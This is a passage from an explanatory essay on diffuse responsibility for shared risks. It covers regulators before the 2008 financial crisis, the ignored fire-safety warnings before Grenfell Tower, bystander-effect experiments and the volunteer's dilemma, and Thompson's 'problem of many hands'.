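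Finn's main defence was that Congress had told the OTS to protect savings banks from their parent companies, and had never asked it to judge what a parent's collapse would do to the economy. He added that other supervisors were responsible for about 85 per cent of AIG, measured by the capital AIG had allocated to its businesses. This explains why the agency did not look at the danger to the banks that had bought AIG's protection, but it does not excuse the agency for misjudging AIG itself, because by Finn's own account it could examine the whole group, and its rating covered risk management and access to cash. *AIG Remains in TARP* (2012), a report by SIGTARP, the watchdog for the American bank rescue fund, records that OTS officials later admitted failures in their regulation of AIG.

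The OTS was therefore only a partial owner of the problem. It could gather information from other supervisors but could not direct them. It may have looked stronger to outsiders than it was, because the European Union had accepted it in 2007 as an equivalent supervisor for the whole group, but Finn conceded that this had given the agency no new powers.

### Northern Rock and the three British authorities

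Britain had fewer regulators than the United States but a similar problem. The Financial Express' *The Bank of England loses a game of chicken*, an opinion column written soon after the system's first serious test, summarised the arrangement: the Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised individual banks, the Bank of England dealt with system-wide crises, and the Treasury provided public money. Officials called the three bodies the Tripartite.

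The crisis at Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage provider, tested the country's regulators. The bank had assets of more than £100 billion and relied heavily on borrowing from other financial firms and on selling the mortgages it had made. In August 2007 fears about American mortgages made banks reluctant to lend to each other, and Northern Rock had trouble renewing its own borrowing. On 14 September it announced that the Bank of England would support it. Customers queued outside its branches and withdrew about £4.6 billion within a few days, in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times. On 17 September the Treasury promised to guarantee their savings.

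All three authorities already knew they were unprepared. They had been rehearsing financial emergencies since 2004, and the rehearsals showed that they still had to decide how to wind up a large failing bank "and by whom". The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) found that the Treasury had not made this work a priority while the economy was doing well. The Treasury started a project on the subject only in early 2007. When the run began, Britain had no special insolvency procedure for banks and no law allowing the government to take one over.

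After the run, the Treasury left the search for a buyer to Northern Rock's directors. The Treasury's lawyers had advised it not to do the directors' job. UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009), a summary of a parliamentary committee's findings, records that the Treasury still regarded the company as in charge even as more and more public money was at risk. No private buyer could raise enough money, and the government nationalised Northern Rock in February 2008.

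The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* blamed the bank's directors first and then the FSA, which it said had "systematically failed" in its duty. It also found that the three authorities had no clear leadership structure. A year and a half later, the committee's *Banking Crisis* (2009) said that nobody had known who was in charge. The authorities had overlapping roles in rescuing a bank, but each had taken a "minimalist view" of its responsibilities, so necessary actions "fell between three stools".

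Nobody had made the Financial Services Authority (FSA) or the Bank of England responsible for the slow build-up of risk before the 2007 run on Northern Rock. The FSA's chairman, Lord Turner, told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that missing this build-up was his agency's "most important failure". The Bank's governor, Mervyn King, admitted that before 2007 the Bank had been wrong to avoid interfering in the FSA's work.

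Britain's first reform after the crisis did not solve the problem. In 2009 Parliament gave the Bank a legal duty to help protect financial stability, but few new powers apart from some for handling failing banks. King complained that the Bank could do no more than "issue sermons or organise burials". The committee also objected that a growing number of bodies had some responsibility for stability, and said that after the next crisis people would ask "Who gets fired?" Both countries later created committees to watch the whole system, the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the United States and the Financial Policy Committee in Britain.

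### The answer to the Queen's question

In November 2008 Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had seen the crisis coming. The British Academy, the national body for the humanities and social sciences, brought together economists, officials and others to discuss her question. Besley and Hennessy sent her a letter afterwards, which they published in *The Global Financial Crisis* (2009).

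In a 2009 letter to the Queen, Tim Besley and Peter Hennessy wrote that many people had foreseen a crisis, although nobody had predicted its exact form, timing or severity. The Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had repeatedly warned that markets were underestimating risk. One large British bank reportedly employed 4,000 risk managers, but most of these specialists studied particular loans or products. Besley and Hennessy wrote that "everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly", but that together they produced imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction".

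This clearly describes a danger that no institution owned, but their final explanation was different. They called the crisis "principally a failure of the collective imagination" of many clever people, most of whom had trusted the banks to manage their risks. That would make the cause closer to disbelief than to diffuse responsibility. Both explanations can be true, because officials with no responsibility for the whole system had little reason to imagine how it might fail.

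The letter's conclusion of collective failure calls for some caution, because the participants included senior people from the Treasury, the Bank and the FSA, for whom it was fairly comfortable. Brittan (2009), whom the Academy had listed as a participant, dissociated himself from the letter's views in *Economists Shuffle the Deckchairs*. In a second letter the following year, Besley and Hennessy quoted a sharper assessment that the Treasury was "ultimately responsible for bringing all this together" and should have spotted the risks. If so, the risks did have something like an owner in Britain, but it did the job poorly. The auditors had found that financial stability took up little of the Treasury's staff time before the crisis.

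### Powers that regulators did not use

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's majority would have found much of this too generous to the regulators. They considered the crisis avoidable and did not accept a lack of power as an excuse. ForexLive's *Fed, SEC Failed To Clamp Down On Excesses In Financial Sector* quotes their conclusion about the regulators: "They had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The SEC could have required the large investment banks to hold more capital to absorb losses, but did not. The New York Fed and other regulators could have restrained Citigroup, one of the largest American banks. The majority added that regulators who lacked authority could have asked for more.

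This objection is convincing for individual firms. Citigroup, the investment banks and Northern Rock all had supervisors, who did not need a new mandate to demand more capital or safer borrowing. The claim about asking for more authority is weaker, because when Born's agency wanted to examine derivatives, Congress responded by removing most of them from its jurisdiction.

All six Democrats on the panel supported the majority's conclusions, and all four Republicans dissented. According to KUNC's *Human action and inaction caused 2008 financial crisis, report concludes* (2011), one of the two dissents criticised the majority's explanation as "too broad". In the other, Peter Wallison mainly blamed government housing policy, which he thought had encouraged risky mortgages. On his view, a regulator for the whole system might have done little good without the power to change that policy.

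When the British Treasury defended its three-part system in 2009, it argued that countries with many different regulatory structures had suffered in the crisis. The Treasury had an interest in defending that system, but the point still counts against any simple claim that a single owner would have prevented the crisis. Lord Turner recalled that respected economists and the International Monetary Fund were still arguing in 2006, and even into 2007, that derivatives had made the world safer, and an official in charge of the whole system might well have believed them.

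The lack of an owner explains why nobody regulated the derivatives market and why nobody had to consider what AIG's failure would do to the banks that relied on it. It also explains much of the confusion over Northern Rock. It explains much less well why supervisors allowed particular banks to take such large risks.

The clearest evidence that ownership helped comes from the crisis itself. Once Treasury officials saw the scale of the Northern Rock problem, they put one senior official in charge of their response, and the National Audit Office judged that this gave everyone involved a clear point of contact. When another British lender, Bradford & Bingley, got into trouble in September 2008, the authorities had already been watching it and the Treasury acted quickly. But by then the Treasury also had a year's experience and a new law allowing it to take over failing banks. It was also dealing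 with a bank that was already failing, which is much easier than persuading a profitable one to change course during a boom.

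## How did fire-safety warnings go unanswered before Grenfell Tower?

Grenfell Tower was a single block of public housing in west London, but more than a dozen organisations had some part in keeping it safe. Just before one in the morning on 14 June 2017, a fire started in the kitchen of a fourth-floor flat. It spread to the cladding, panels that builders had fixed to the outside walls during a recent refurbishment, and then quickly up the tower. The fire killed 72 people. Eighteen of them were children, according to the Associated Press' *Police say dozens of people and organizations could be charged* (2026).

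Each panel had two thin sheets of aluminium around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns easily. A public inquiry under Sir Martin Moore-Bick, a retired judge, concluded in 2019 that the cladding was the main reason the fire spread so fast and that it did not comply with the building regulations. The inquiry's final report, in September 2024, explained how such a material came to be used on the tower. The Week's *A timeline of Grenfell* quotes the report's conclusion that all 72 deaths were "avoidable".

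Much of the knowledge needed to avoid them already existed. Richard Millett, lead counsel to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry (2022), said in his closing statement that many people had known about each of the risks that led to the disaster. These were the main organisations involved:

| Organisation | Part in the tower's safety |
|---|---|
| Department for Communities and Local Government | Wrote the official guidance on the building regulations |
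| Building Research Establishment (BRE) | Tested materials and studied fires for the department |
| British Board of Agrément (BBA) and other certifiers | Issued certificates for building products |
| Arconic | Made the cladding panels |
| Celotex and Kingspan | Made the insulation behind the panels |
| Studio E | Architect for the refurbishment |
| Rydon | Main contractor |
| Harley Façades | Cladding subcontractor |
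| Exova | Advised on fire safety |
| Kensington and Chelsea council | Owned the tower, and approved the building work through its building control officers |
| Kensington and Chelsea Tenant Management Organisation (TMO) | Managed the tower for the council |
| London Fire Brigade | Fought fires and prepared for them |

### The coroner's letter

On 3 July 2009 a fire at Lakanal House, a tower block in south London, killed three women and three children. The coroner, Frances Kirkham, sent her recommendations to Eric Pickles, the Secretary of State for Communities and Local Government, on 28 March 2013 in a letter, *Lakanal House fire 3 July 2009* (2013). She wrote it under Rule 43 of the Coroners Rules, which let coroners recommend action to people who could reduce a future risk to life (IFSEC Insider, *Eric Pickles Dismisses Lakanal House Advice*).

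Kirkham asked for a review of Approved Document B, the official guide to meeting building fire-safety rules. She also wanted owners of tall residential blocks to keep information about each building on site, for example in a box that firefighters could open. Inside Housing's *Lakanal judge* reports that she thought it unclear when residents should stay in their flats and when they should leave. She also wrote to the local council, the London Fire Brigade and an industry body, but only the department could rewrite the national guidance.

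Pickles had 56 days by law to answer, and he replied on 20 May, three days before the deadline (Pickles, 2013). He promised several actions but rejected the information boxes as "unnecessary and disproportionate", according to Inside Housing's *Recommendation rejected by Pickles as ‘disproportionate’ in 2013 repeated in Grenfell Tower*. That September the head of the London Fire Brigade wrote to Brandon Lewis, a minister in the department, about matters that still needed government action after Lakanal. The department published "clarified" guidance after Grenfell, which the housing journalist Peter Apps sees as a sign of how much of an opportunity it had missed.

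At least the part of this warning about guidance had an owner, since Pickles refused the information boxes and gave a reason. The department accepted that it had work to do on the review, but the coroner could require it only to reply, not to do the work. The UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 recommendations* (2025) lists an "owner" for each recommendation made after Grenfell and tracks its progress.

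### An unexplained phrase in the guidance

A proper review might have uncovered a gap that two people working on the guidance already knew about. The relevant paragraph restricted combustible insulation on tall buildings but did not cover panels used for other purposes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* traces the gap's discovery to a fire at a building called The Edge, where flames exposed the plastic cores of decorative panels. In March 2005 BRE reported that the fire would have spread just as fast if the construction had complied with the guidance.

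Brian Martin and Anthony Burd, who were revising the guidance, considered a rule for "insulation or any other material" in the outer walls of buildings with a storey at least 18 metres above the ground. They decided this would ban too much. In late 2006, after the public consultation ended, they instead added the words "filler material" to a paragraph about insulation. Both later said they had meant this to include the cores of panels, and had wanted builders to work out for themselves what it covered.

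Nobody explained this to the builders. Martin and Burd bypassed the independent committee that normally examined such changes. Martin accepted that they had made this change quietly to avoid a fuss. In the four years or so before Grenfell, people in the industry asked him what "filler material" meant. In March 2016, at a meeting of a fairly small industry group, he said for the first time that it covered the cores of panels. The inquiry thought he could have told senior officials about the confusion, although he would then have had to explain how the phrase got into the guidance.

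The department expected designers to think beyond the wording of the guidance, but many designers treated it as a set of instructions. Each side could therefore assume that the other had dealt with the danger. Another part of the guidance made the misunderstanding worse by appearing to allow panels with combustible cores if their surfaces met a standard called Class 0. Millett pointed out that the type of panel later used at Grenfell had met this standard even though it had burned fiercely in government tests in 2001.

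BRE was supposed to tell the department when real fires showed that the guidance was not working. From 2006 to 2017, BRE had about £100,000 a year for this work, and its staff had about 15 minutes for each fire they reported on. Fires involving cladding were a high priority, but fires abroad were a low one. The department, which owned the guidance and paid for this limited check, took the results as support for its view that the guidance on combustible materials was adequate.

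### The residents' complaints

In November 2016 the Grenfell Action Group, a residents' group, wrote on its blog that only a catastrophe would expose the TMO's failings. Its members had raised concerns about things they could observe, such as fire instructions and access for emergency vehicles. They could not see inside the panels, so their warnings were less specific than the coroner's.

The TMO was the obvious body to deal with these complaints, but the council could also have stepped in because it still owned the tower and was supposed to oversee the TMO. The council had appointed the TMO in 1996 to carry out some but not all of its housing work, as the Grenfell Tower Inquiry notes, and 250 council staff had moved there. This split meant that the council and the TMO could each leave a complaint to the other. Millett told the inquiry that the evidence could support a finding of failures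 both within the TMO and in the council's oversight of it.

The TMO's managers had also come to regard some of the most persistent residents as troublemakers, which made it easier to dismiss what they said. A better response could have led to other improvements, even if it might not have revealed the danger of the cladding. Celotex, for example, later accused the council and the TMO of neglecting their duties over the devices that automatically close flat doors to hold back smoke. After a fire killed 168 people in Hong Kong in November 2025, a judge-led committee found that proper handling of complaints might have removed the hazards, according to Inquisitr's *Hong Kong authorities charge two firms and seven people with manslaughter* (2026).

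### Who was supposed to check the wall?

The fire at Lakanal House did make at least one person involved in the refurbishment worry about Grenfell. On 12 November 2014 Claire Williams, who managed the project for the TMO, emailed Rydon to ask how well the new cladding would resist fire. She said she had just had a "Lakanal moment". Arconic later argued that Rydon should have checked the cladding after her email.

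Several other people could have checked. Exova had advised that the refurbishment would not make fire more likely to spread up the outside of the tower, and Arconic complained that Exova had promised a further analysis of the wall but never delivered it. Celotex said Studio E had trusted Harley's assurance that the insulation complied with the rules. Harley said it had relied on Studio E, Rydon, Exova and the council, among others. The council's building control officers had to approve the finished work, but Celotex accused them of doing so without a proper investigation.

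Millett told the Grenfell Tower Inquiry it must have noticed how many witnesses thought that something was "somebody else's job, but never bothered to check". In 2024 the inquiry similarly concluded that the people who had helped to choose the materials in the outer wall each thought someone else was responsible for making sure the materials were safe. This is a particularly clear case of diffuse responsibility, because the organisations were working on the same wall and could have asked one another.

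By the closing statements, most of these organisations were blaming each other. Millett had predicted a "merry-go-round of buck-passing" when the inquiry opened, and he now described a "spider's web of blame". Arconic blamed the insulation and the wall's designers. Celotex and Kingspan blamed Arconic's panels. Harley blamed all three manufacturers, the certifiers and the government. Millett observed that if everything the parties had said was correct, nobody was to blame for the fire.

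Millett left it to the inquiry to decide which accusations were justified, and some clearly could be. But the organisations faced possible lawsuits and prosecutions, so their statements are weak evidence of what anyone had believed during the refurbishment. Emails from the time are more reliable, and Millett noted that many witnesses had admitted fault only when lawyers showed them such documents, if at all.

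### Dishonesty and incompetence

Companies concealed or misrepresented some of the most important information about the cladding materials, so it never became a warning. The Associated Press reported that the inquiry accused the companies that made and sold the materials of "systematic dishonesty". Even if a single institution had been responsible for responding to warnings, it could not have acted on test results it had never seen.

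Arconic's panels could be riveted flat or folded into box-like shapes called cassettes. In late 2004 the cassette version reached only class E in a French fire test, much worse than the class B that Arconic claimed for its panels. The BBA, which certified the panels, did not receive this result, and Arconic blamed the testing laboratory for not passing it on. Celotex accused Arconic of hiding the relevant tests and continuing to sell the cassettes, including for Grenfell.

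Celotex misled people about its insulation. It admitted placing fire-resistant magnesium oxide inside a test wall in May 2014 to help the insulation pass, and it left this out of its sales literature. The company argued that the omission made no difference because the designers had not read the literature properly. Kingspan admitted "shortcomings" in the testing and certification of its insulation over nine years.

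Dividing the work among so many organisations probably made the dishonesty easier to get away with. A local building control officer had helped Kingspan obtain a certificate that wrongly described its insulation as having limited combustibility, and others could then rely on that certificate without examining the tests. A single regulator with the power to demand the original results would have had a better chance of finding the problem. The government has since created a Building Safety Regulator and plans to combine more of these responsibilities under a single construction regulator.

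But the department already had the results of the 2001 tests, and its own guidance remained unclear. In 2022 it apologised for its "failure to realise" that the system for regulating building safety was "broken", as Dunton (2022) reported in *Grenfell*. An institution responsible for acting on information can fail as badly by not understanding it as by never receiving it. Millett advised the inquiry not to guess what would have happened if one decision had been different, because too many causes had combined. The same caution applies to any claim that a single regulator would have prevented the fire.

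### The criminal investigation

The inquiry had no power to decide whether anyone had broken the law. The Metropolitan Police examined the roles of more than 15,000 people and 700 organisations in a separate investigation. LBC's *Police seek to charge up to 57 individuals and 20 organisations* (2026) put the investigation's cost at about £150 million by May 2026, by which time the police had made one arrest.

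On 30 September 2026 the police announced that they had sent prosecutors their full files on 54 people and 20 companies and organisations. The police asked prosecutors to consider charges including corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud and misconduct in public office, according to Reuters' *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire*. By late 2026 prosecutors had announced no charges, but they had promised decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary on 14 June 2027.

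The files cover both Kensington and Chelsea council and the government department now called the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government, which has the most control over the national guidance. The council could face prosecution, but The Week notes that the ministry is immune. The government publicly accepted responsibility in its *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (2025), apologising for failing in its "fundamental duty" to keep the residents safe.

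## Does the presence of others make people less likely to raise an alarm?

At Grenfell, many of the people who could have checked the cladding thought somebody else was doing it. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem since the 1960s. They stage a small emergency, vary how many people seem to know about it, and time how long anyone takes to get help. A person is usually less likely to help when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. The victim may still have a good chance of getting help, because more people are there to give it.

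### The murder of Kitty Genovese

Research on this question began with a newspaper story that was largely wrong. In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York, and The New York Times reported that 38 people had watched from their homes for more than half an hour without calling the police. Preachers and professors blamed moral decay and the coldness of city life.

According to Lumen Learning's *Group Behavior*, later researchers found no evidence that 38 people had passively watched the murder, and police records showed that some people had tried to call for help. Thompson Rivers University's *Experimental Research* points out that only six eyewitnesses testified at the trial, and that none of them had realised the attack was lethal. In 2016 the Times admitted that its story had "grossly exaggerated the number of witnesses and what they had perceived".

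In the corrected account, people who did not understand what they were hearing had not left a known emergency to their neighbours, so they do not illustrate diffuse responsibility. But the experiments that the story inspired do not depend on its being true.

### A seizure over the intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) repeated the newspaper's account but doubted that apathy explained it. They invited New York University students to discuss their personal problems over an intercom, each from a separate room. Only one microphone worked at a time, and the experimenter said he would not be listening. Every voice the students heard was a recording.

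One of the recorded speakers mentioned early on that he was prone to seizures. When his turn came again, he began to stammer and choke, and begged for help. The recording cut him off after about two minutes. An assistant was sitting at the end of the corridor, so a student only had to leave the room and tell her. The researchers stopped the experiment if the student had not come out within six minutes.

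The students differed in how many people they thought could hear the seizure:

| Listeners, including the student | Students tested | Reported it before the victim was cut off | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| 2 | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| 5 | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

All of the students who thought they were the only listener eventually reported the seizure, compared with only 62 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

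Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still deciding whether to help. Personality tests did not predict who would help.

Students in the larger groups knew that others were listening but said that this had made no difference to them. Their lower response rates suggest that it had. Investigators who ask officials after a disaster why they did nothing should therefore be careful with the answers, because even an honest answer may be wrong.

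The experiment was small, and 20 of 65 students later ticked a box saying it had crossed their minds that the seizure might be fake. The researchers judged from the students' behaviour at the time that nearly all of them had believed it was real.

If listeners decided independently, the victim would have been about equally likely to get help by the time the recording cut him off, whether one, two or five people were listening. A single listener had an 85 per cent chance of reporting the seizure. With two listeners at 62 per cent each, the chance that at least one would report it was about 86 per cent, and with five at 31 per cent each it was 1 − 0.69⁵, or about 84 per cent. The larger group did worse mainly because it was slower. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a lone listener would have helped about half the time, while a group of five would not have helped at all.

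### Smoke in a waiting room

In their other well-known experiment, described in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latané and Darley let people see one another. Male students filled in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room through a wall vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke within six minutes. When a student sat with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing, only 10 per cent reported it.

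The researchers also put three ordinary students in the room together. If each had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98 per cent of the groups. Somebody did so in only three of the eight groups, and the other five kept quiet even after smoke had filled the room, according to a textbook hosted by Central New Mexico Community College. Unlike in the seizure experiment, a group was much less likely than a person alone to report the danger.

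The students who stayed had mostly found a harmless explanation. Some thought the smoke was steam or vapour from the air conditioning.

### Why people hold back

Latané and Darley broke a bystander's response into steps, which EBSCO's *Bystander intervention and social psychology* summarises. A person has to notice the event, interpret it as an emergency, accept responsibility for acting, work out what to do and do it. The presence of other people can interfere with several of these steps.

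Someone who is unsure whether smoke means fire will look at the others in the room. If they are all trying to appear calm while they make up their own minds, each will see calm faces and conclude that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It probably explains much of what happened in the smoke experiment, because staying put was dangerous for the students themselves and they had little reason to leave the problem to somebody else. Since the problem is that people don't believe there is a danger, the remedy is to get them to state their own judgment before they hear anyone else's.

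Diffusion of responsibility affects people who already think the emergency is real. They feel less of a duty to act, expect less of the blame if nobody does, and may assume that someone else has already gone for help. The seizure experiment is better evidence for this explanation because the students could not see or hear how the other listeners were reacting. The remedy is to make one person responsible and tell everyone who it is.

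People may also keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. A false alarm is more embarrassing when more people are watching. This fear can stop someone from speaking up even if they believe the danger is real and that they ought to report it. Naming an owner would not help much if the owner is afraid of being laughed at, and an organisation would do better to make false alarms less embarrassing for the people who raise them. The seizure experiment did not entirely rule out this fear, since some students worried about overreacting or spoiling the study.

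### Violent men and street fights

Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, combined studies from the 1960s to 2010, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, which is modest and much smaller than the seizure experiment might suggest. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Fischer and colleagues thought this was because people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly and clearly, which makes them more likely to help. Other bystanders may also provide support against an attacker.

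In an earlier experiment by Fischer, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. According to The Psychologist, when the man was small and thin, 50 per cent of participants who were alone went to help, but only 6 per cent of those sitting with another person did. When he was large and threatening, 44 per cent of those alone and 40 per cent of those with another person helped.

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied real emergencies in *Would I be Helped?*, using security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. They counted bystanders as intervening if they tried to calm the conflict, separated the people involved or comforted a victim. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 per cent of the conflicts, and the odds of intervention were about 10 per cent higher for each additional bystander.

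Even so, fewer than four of the about 16 bystanders at an average conflict intervened. Philpot and colleagues did not test whether each person would have been more likely to act if alone, so their findings are compatible with the bystander effect. They also defined intervention fairly broadly, counting even an open-handed calming gesture, and their footage came from city centres with many bars and restaurants. But the study is strong evidence against the popular belief that a crowd will usually stand by and watch.

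### What everyone at work already knows

Employees often know about a problem that their manager does not. *The Voice Bystander Effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) examined whether they keep quiet partly because their colleagues know about it too. In a field study of employees and in experiments, people felt less personally responsible for raising an issue when they thought their colleagues also knew about it.

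Employees may feel the least need to report the problems that most of their colleagues already know about. A manager who hears nothing may then conclude that all is well. Talking to colleagues might make employees even less likely to report a problem if they learn only that everyone else knows too.

Employees have other reasons to stay silent, such as fear of their boss or a belief that nothing will change. Experiments help because they can vary what colleagues know while keeping everything else the same. Real cases are harder to interpret. The people at the CIA who opened the March 2000 cable about Hazmi may each have left it to the others to tell the FBI, but some may not have seen why it mattered.

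### The volunteer's dilemma

People can each leave it to someone else to raise an alarm, even when they are neither embarrassed nor mistaken about the danger. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) showed this with a simple game and connected it to Darley and Latané's work.

Suppose N people see a danger. If anyone raises the alarm, each of them gains b. Anyone who raises it also loses c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same moment, without talking. A lone observer would always raise the alarm, because b − c is greater than zero. With two or more observers, each would prefer that someone else raise it.

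Diekmann looked for an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Suppose that everyone behaves in the same way and stays silent with probability q. The solution takes four steps:

1. A person who acts gets b − c for certain.
2. A person who stays silent gets b unless the other N − 1 people all stay silent too. The chance of that is q^(N−1), so silence is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average.
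3. People will sometimes act and sometimes stay silent only if both choices are worth the same to them. Setting b − c equal to b(1 − q^(N−1)) gives q^(N−1) = c/b, and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).
4. Nobody acts if all N people stay silent. The probability of this is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

The table gives the results when acting costs a tenth of the benefit, and then the chance of complete silence when it costs half:

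| Observers | Each stays silent (c/b = 0.1) | Nobody acts (c/b = 0.1) | Nobody acts (c/b = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 25% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | 42% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 46% |

Adding observers makes complete silence more likely. As the third step shows, the chance that all the others stay silent must equal c/b for each person, however many others there are. Each person also stays silent more often as the group grows, so the chance that nobody acts rises towards c/b but never goes above it. The cost of acting therefore matters more than the number of observers. With ten observers, raising the cost from a tenth of the benefit to half makes complete silence about six times as likely.

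The extra observers also benefit nobody in this equilibrium, because each person's average gain is b − c, the same as if they always raised the alarm themselves.

The game has better equilibria in which one person always acts and the rest stay silent. The person who acts is no worse off than before, since if they stayed silent nobody would act, and everyone else gets the full benefit without acting. But nothing in the game determines who that person should be. Appointing an owner solves this, provided that the owner can deal with the danger alone and everyone knows who the owner is.

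People do not follow the formula closely. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, had people play the game once in groups of 3 to about 100, with two levels of cost. Their willingness to volunteer did not fall steadily as the groups grew, and the higher cost reduced it only in the smallest groups. In other experiments, too, people have generally volunteered more often than the equilibrium predicts. *Let George Do It*, an economics paper, observes that it is not hard to find large groups that have overcome the temptation to leave a task to others. In the street conflicts, intervention was also more likely when more people were present.

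The model still shows that shared knowledge can lead to silence among sensible people who all want someone to act, but its percentages are a poor basis for predicting how often this will happen.

### From people to agencies

All of these pressures can affect officials when a warning goes to a long list of recipients. An analyst may leave the reply to others on the list, or take a quiet week as a sign that other offices have checked and found nothing. A junior official may not want to raise a false alarm in front of senior ones. These pressures are weaker when danger is obvious, but that probably helps little here, because an unclear phrase in building guidance is harder to recognise as an emergency than a violent man is.

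The reassuring findings about street conflicts do not apply very well to cross-cutting risks. One bystander may be able to calm a fight, so a high chance that somebody will step in is useful to the victim. It is less useful for a cross-cutting risk, which often needs several bodies to act together, as the search for Mihdhar needed both the CIA and the FBI.

Agencies also have written duties, which can specify in advance who should respond. The students in the seizure experiment had no way of arranging this. But written duties can also prevent people from helping. Luxembourg's weather service had no power to activate an emergency plan, however worried its forecasters were, whereas any student could have walked down the corridor to help.

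Legal advice can make officials more or less willing to act. It helped keep the British Treasury out of the search for a buyer for Northern Rock, whereas correct advice in August 2001 would have let an experienced FBI agent look for Mihdhar. A bystander in the street may worry about ending up in court, but rarely has to wait for a legal opinion before acting.

Budgets change the problem more fundamentally. In Diekmann's game, acting is worthwhile for every observer, even one who is alone. An agency, however, may have to pay the whole cost of a response while most of the benefit goes to people whom other agencies serve. If its managers count only their own agency's gains, they may do nothing even when they are the only ones who know. This inaction is not diffusion of responsibility, and making the agency the sole recipient of the warning would not help unless somebody also funded the response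 or held the agency to account for the result. Agencies may also compete for a task that brings money or prestige, which strangers at an emergency seldom do.

Agencies should find it easier than the students did to learn whether anyone is acting. The seizure was over in about two minutes, and the students could not ask one another who was going for help. Officials often have days or months, and a phone call may be enough to discover that nobody is dealing with the warning.

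## Who is responsible when many people each contributed a little?

Many of the people who might have stopped the disasters described so far made only a small mistake, or did nothing when a phone call might have helped. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Dennis Thompson (1980) used the name "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of saying which government officials are morally responsible for a result.

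### Blaming the leader or the organisation

One common answer is to blame whoever was in charge. Thompson objects that the head of a large organisation often could not have prevented the harm, so real punishment would be unfair. In practice, leaders who "take responsibility" usually suffer little. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, quotes his original article, where he called this a "ritual" that makes the leader look brave and often ends inquiry into what other officials did.

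Another answer is to blame the organisation as a whole. Thompson does not object to fining organisations, but he thinks it is a mistake to blame only them, because that would make every member equally guilty or equally innocent, including the analyst who protested and the manager who ignored her. Individuals will also bear much of the cost of any penalty and have to carry out any reforms.

Thompson criticises the 9/11 Commission for avoiding individual blame. Its analysis of management used phrases such as "information was not shared", which are little help to someone who wants to redesign the office that failed to share it. One co-chair later explained that a list of bad actors "would have blown the commission apart". Thompson's criticism is a little harsh, because the Commission did follow individual officials step by step, under false names such as "Jane" and "Dave". But he is right that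 reformers need this detail about what individuals did, even if they do not want to punish anyone.

The political scientist Mark Bovens developed Thompson's idea. He wrote in 1998 that complex organisations can turn conscious human decisions into "a sort of 'act of God'", which seems independent of anything a particular person did (quoted in Duijf and Van De Putte, *The problem of no hands*, 2021). He later described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as an oversight committee. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) explains that the actor must justify its conduct to the forum, which can question, judge and possibly punish the actor. The test of ownership requires an owner to answer for the result, and Bovens's definition adds that the owner must answer to someone in particular.

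### The argument for a responsibility gap

Ibo van de Poel, Lambèr Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart define the problem more strictly than Thompson. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of their book, *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, it arises when people can reasonably hold a collective responsible for an outcome but not any of its members. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2011), Van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues had already described it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility, with climate change as their example.

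The argument that such gaps exist has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if their action or inaction helped to cause it.
2. They must also have known enough to foresee it.
3. They must have had a reasonable alternative.
4. In a large organisation, every official may fail to meet at least one of these conditions.
5. A harm can therefore occur for which no official is responsible, even though the officials together caused it, knew enough to foresee it and could have prevented it.

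Suppose the flood in the invented town reaches the warehouse, the carbide explodes and children in the nursery are hurt. The three people involved each seem to have a different excuse. The planner says a call from him would have changed nothing, because the fire service already knew about the carbide. The forecaster says she didn't know about it. The fire inspector says he had no power to order flood work.

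The planner's excuse is about causation. Thompson (2017) points out in *Designing Responsibility* that if "someone else would have done it" excuses one person, it excuses everyone else in the same position, and then nobody is responsible. The planner's version is even weaker, because nobody else did act. If his call would have got the drums moved, his silence was one of the causes.

The cause of the harm is harder to identify if one call would not have been enough. *Being implicated* describes three passers-by, unaware of one another, who each hear a man crying for help under a fallen beam. Two people could have lifted the beam, but nobody stops, and he dies. No passer-by could have saved him alone, so it seems wrong to explain his death by any one person's indifference.

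Braham and van Hees use a test in *Voids or Fragmentation* that gives a clearer answer. An action or omission counts as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. If any two of the passers-by stayed away, that was enough to doom the man. One absence was not enough, because the other two people could still have lifted the beam. Each person's absence was a necessary part of a pair of absences that was enough, so all three were causes. The same reasoning applies to a warning that needed two agencies to act when neither did.

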